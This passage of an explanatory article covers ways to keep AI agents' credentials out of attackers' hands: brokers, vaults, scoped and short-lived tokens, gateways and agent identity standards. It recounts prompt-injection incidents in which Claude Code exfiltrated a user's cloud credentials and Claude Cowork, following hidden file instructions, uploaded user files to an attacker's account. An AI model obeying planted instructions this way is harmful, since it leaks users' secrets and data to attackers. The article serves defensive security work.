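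In February 2026, during an internal exercise described by Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions to read the file containing the employee's Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The request came from the user, so the model had little reason to suspect it. A broker would have prevented this theft, as long as the credentials were not also stored in a file.

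The other incident involved Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an Anthropic API key that belonged to the attacker. Claude used that key to upload the user's other files to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's servers, which Cowork needs to contact. None of the user's credentials leaked, so hiding them better would not have prevented the upload.

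Anthropic fixed this by having the proxy reject any request to Anthropic's servers without the session's own token. A broker that always writes the authorization header itself might have had the same effect, since it would have replaced the attacker's key with the user's. Anthropic concluded more broadly that approving a domain makes every function on that domain available to an attacker.

Kenney and colleagues scored the risk from eight threats by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from one to five. They judged that a vault reduces the score for a secret pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but reduces it only from 25 to 12 for prompt injection and from 20 to 15 for a connection with too many permissions.

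### Limiting the damage

Several stages lead from the introduction of a credential to a thief's continued use of it. A broker acts on the first two, and other measures limit the later ones.

| Measure | Stage it limits | What it doesn't stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credential broker | Introduction and propagation | Harmful calls to approved services |
| Narrow permissions | Execution | Harm within those permissions |
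| Short lifetime | Persistence | Use before the token expires |
| Token tied to one holder | Execution and persistence, when a thief has only the token | Misuse by the agent itself |
| Authorisation outside the model | Execution | Harmful calls that the rules allow |

For the email assistant, the user could create a token that only allows writing bug reports in two repositories. The false Anna could then file a misleading report but not delete "payroll". In OpenAI's GitHub example, the developer also limits the agent to two tools, one for searching bug reports and one for reading them.

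Not every service offers such fine-grained permissions. Cloudflare suggests that the broker enforce such limits itself, for example by forwarding only requests that read data. A broker for the email assistant could forward requests that create a bug report in a listed repository and reject all others. A broker's rules can also change during a task. In one of Cloudflare's examples, a sandbox is allowed to contact GitHub while it downloads the code it needs, then loses network access before the agent continues.

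Short-lived credentials help when a thief is slow to use them. Someone who copies a token at a random moment has, on average, half its lifetime left. Permit.io's temporary Amazon credentials last between 15 minutes and 12 hours, so a thief would have an average of seven and a half minutes with the shortest and six hours with the longest. In the provider thefts, intruders tried some of the keys within hours. A 15-minute credential would have been useless to most of these intruders, though an automated script could still use one in seconds.

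A replacement token doesn't always take effect immediately. Anthropic's vaults pass it to sessions already running, but in OpenAI's sandboxes, a running session keeps the old credential until the developer starts a new session. Deleting a token from OpenAI's vault doesn't revoke it at GitHub, so a thief could keep using a copy.

Unlike a bearer token, a token tied to one holder works only if the sender also proves it has a private key, usually by signing part of each request. Ganesan proposes keeping this key in hardware, as passkeys do for people. A stolen copy of the token is then useless on another computer. This does not protect against the false Anna's email, because the agent that obeys it is the legitimate holder.

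*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) combines several of these measures for agents that pass work to other agents. Each handover produces a new short-lived token that is tied to its holder and can't have more permissions than the one before. A broker of about 160 lines of code checks the token's signature, holder and restrictions before every tool call, without consulting a model. It blocked all four attacks in the paper's tests, including token theft and a compromised helper agent, while an ordinary setup blocked none. But a hijacked agent can still do anything its token permits, so the protection depends on how narrow those permissions are.

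Authorisation outside the model means that ordinary code decides whether each call may go ahead. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a gateway fills in the real credential only after it has approved the call, so any tools that bypass the gateway have no credential to use. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a similar proxy for a healthcare company. That proxy also limits the number and size of the agent's requests, which slows down bulk theft but doesn't stop a single deletion, since that needs only one small request.

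The code needs a record of what the user wanted. Ganesan proposes *mandates*, which are statements a person signs to specify what the agent may do. If the user signs a mandate to file one bug report in Anna's product repository, the broker can reject a deletion, a second report or a report elsewhere without interpreting anyone's email. It still can't check whether the text of the report is accurate.

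### An identity for the agent

If the assistant uses the user's token, GitHub can't distinguish the assistant's requests from the user's, so it can't apply stricter rules to the assistant. Cowork partly solves this by giving each session its own token, which has reduced permissions and can be revoked without revoking the user's. Anthropic hasn't settled whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of its user, and expects a mixture of the two.

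There is no agreed standard yet. In February, NIST, the US standards agency, was still asking basic questions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), such as what information an agent's identity should include, whether that identity should last beyond a single task, and how to issue and revoke an agent's keys. NIST received more than 600 formal responses and, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, is planning a project to demonstrate possible solutions. In October, NIST published design principles in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

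The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on the same problem. Its OAuth group has been examining whether OAuth's old assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement, Flanagan reports in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (2026). She cautions that a proposal doesn't become a standard just because the group discusses it.

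The proposals are also easy to confuse. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two independent proposals called AAuth. One, by Dick Hardt, now contributes to work at the OpenID Foundation, another standards body. The other, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth. A separate IETF group is working on AIMS, a system for managing the identities of AI agents.

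Ordinary software can already exchange a token that proves its identity for a very short-lived access token. Cloudflare points out that many services don't support this, so developers have to build the exchange themselves. A common standard would probably help most, because GitHub and other services could then enforce limits on each agent without relying on every customer to configure a broker correctly.

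Identifying agents can reduce their users' privacy. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks how identification affects the people agents act for. If an assistant showed the same identity to a pharmacy and an employer, for example, the two could link its visits and learn something about its user.

### Passwords and signatures

Placeholders work when a program sends the secret unchanged, but not when it has to calculate with it. Amazon's cloud service, for example, requires a signature that the sender computes from a secret key and the contents of the request. A program in the sandbox would compute the signature from the placeholder, and Amazon would reject it. Some programs fail as soon as they start because they check the key's format and the placeholder doesn't match.

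Permit.io's broker solves the Amazon case by signing the request itself. OpenAI more generally advises developers to keep the credential in their application and give the agent a tool that performs the operation. The agent could then request a signature without ever reading the key. The developer still has to decide what the tool may sign, because an attacker who can get any document signed hardly needs the key.

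Hiding a password from an agent is harder when the agent has to log in through a web page. The agent could type a placeholder, and a broker that edits request bodies could replace it with the password when the browser submits the form. This should work on simple sites, and the host check would stop the broker from sending the password to a convincing fake login page. It would fail on sites whose pages encrypt or otherwise transform the password before sending it.

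After a login succeeds, the site usually sends back a session cookie, a string that keeps the user logged in. The browser stores the cookie inside the sandbox, where the agent's code may be able to read it. Anyone who copies the cookie can often use the account until the session ends, without learning the password. A developer could run the browser outside the sandbox and let the agent control it only through clicks and typing. This would keep the cookie away from the agent's code, but it would not prevent harmful clicks.

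A network proxy doesn't help when the agent needs a password to open an encrypted file on the same computer, because there is no network request to intercept. The developer would have to write a trusted program that opens the file and returns only the parts the task requires.
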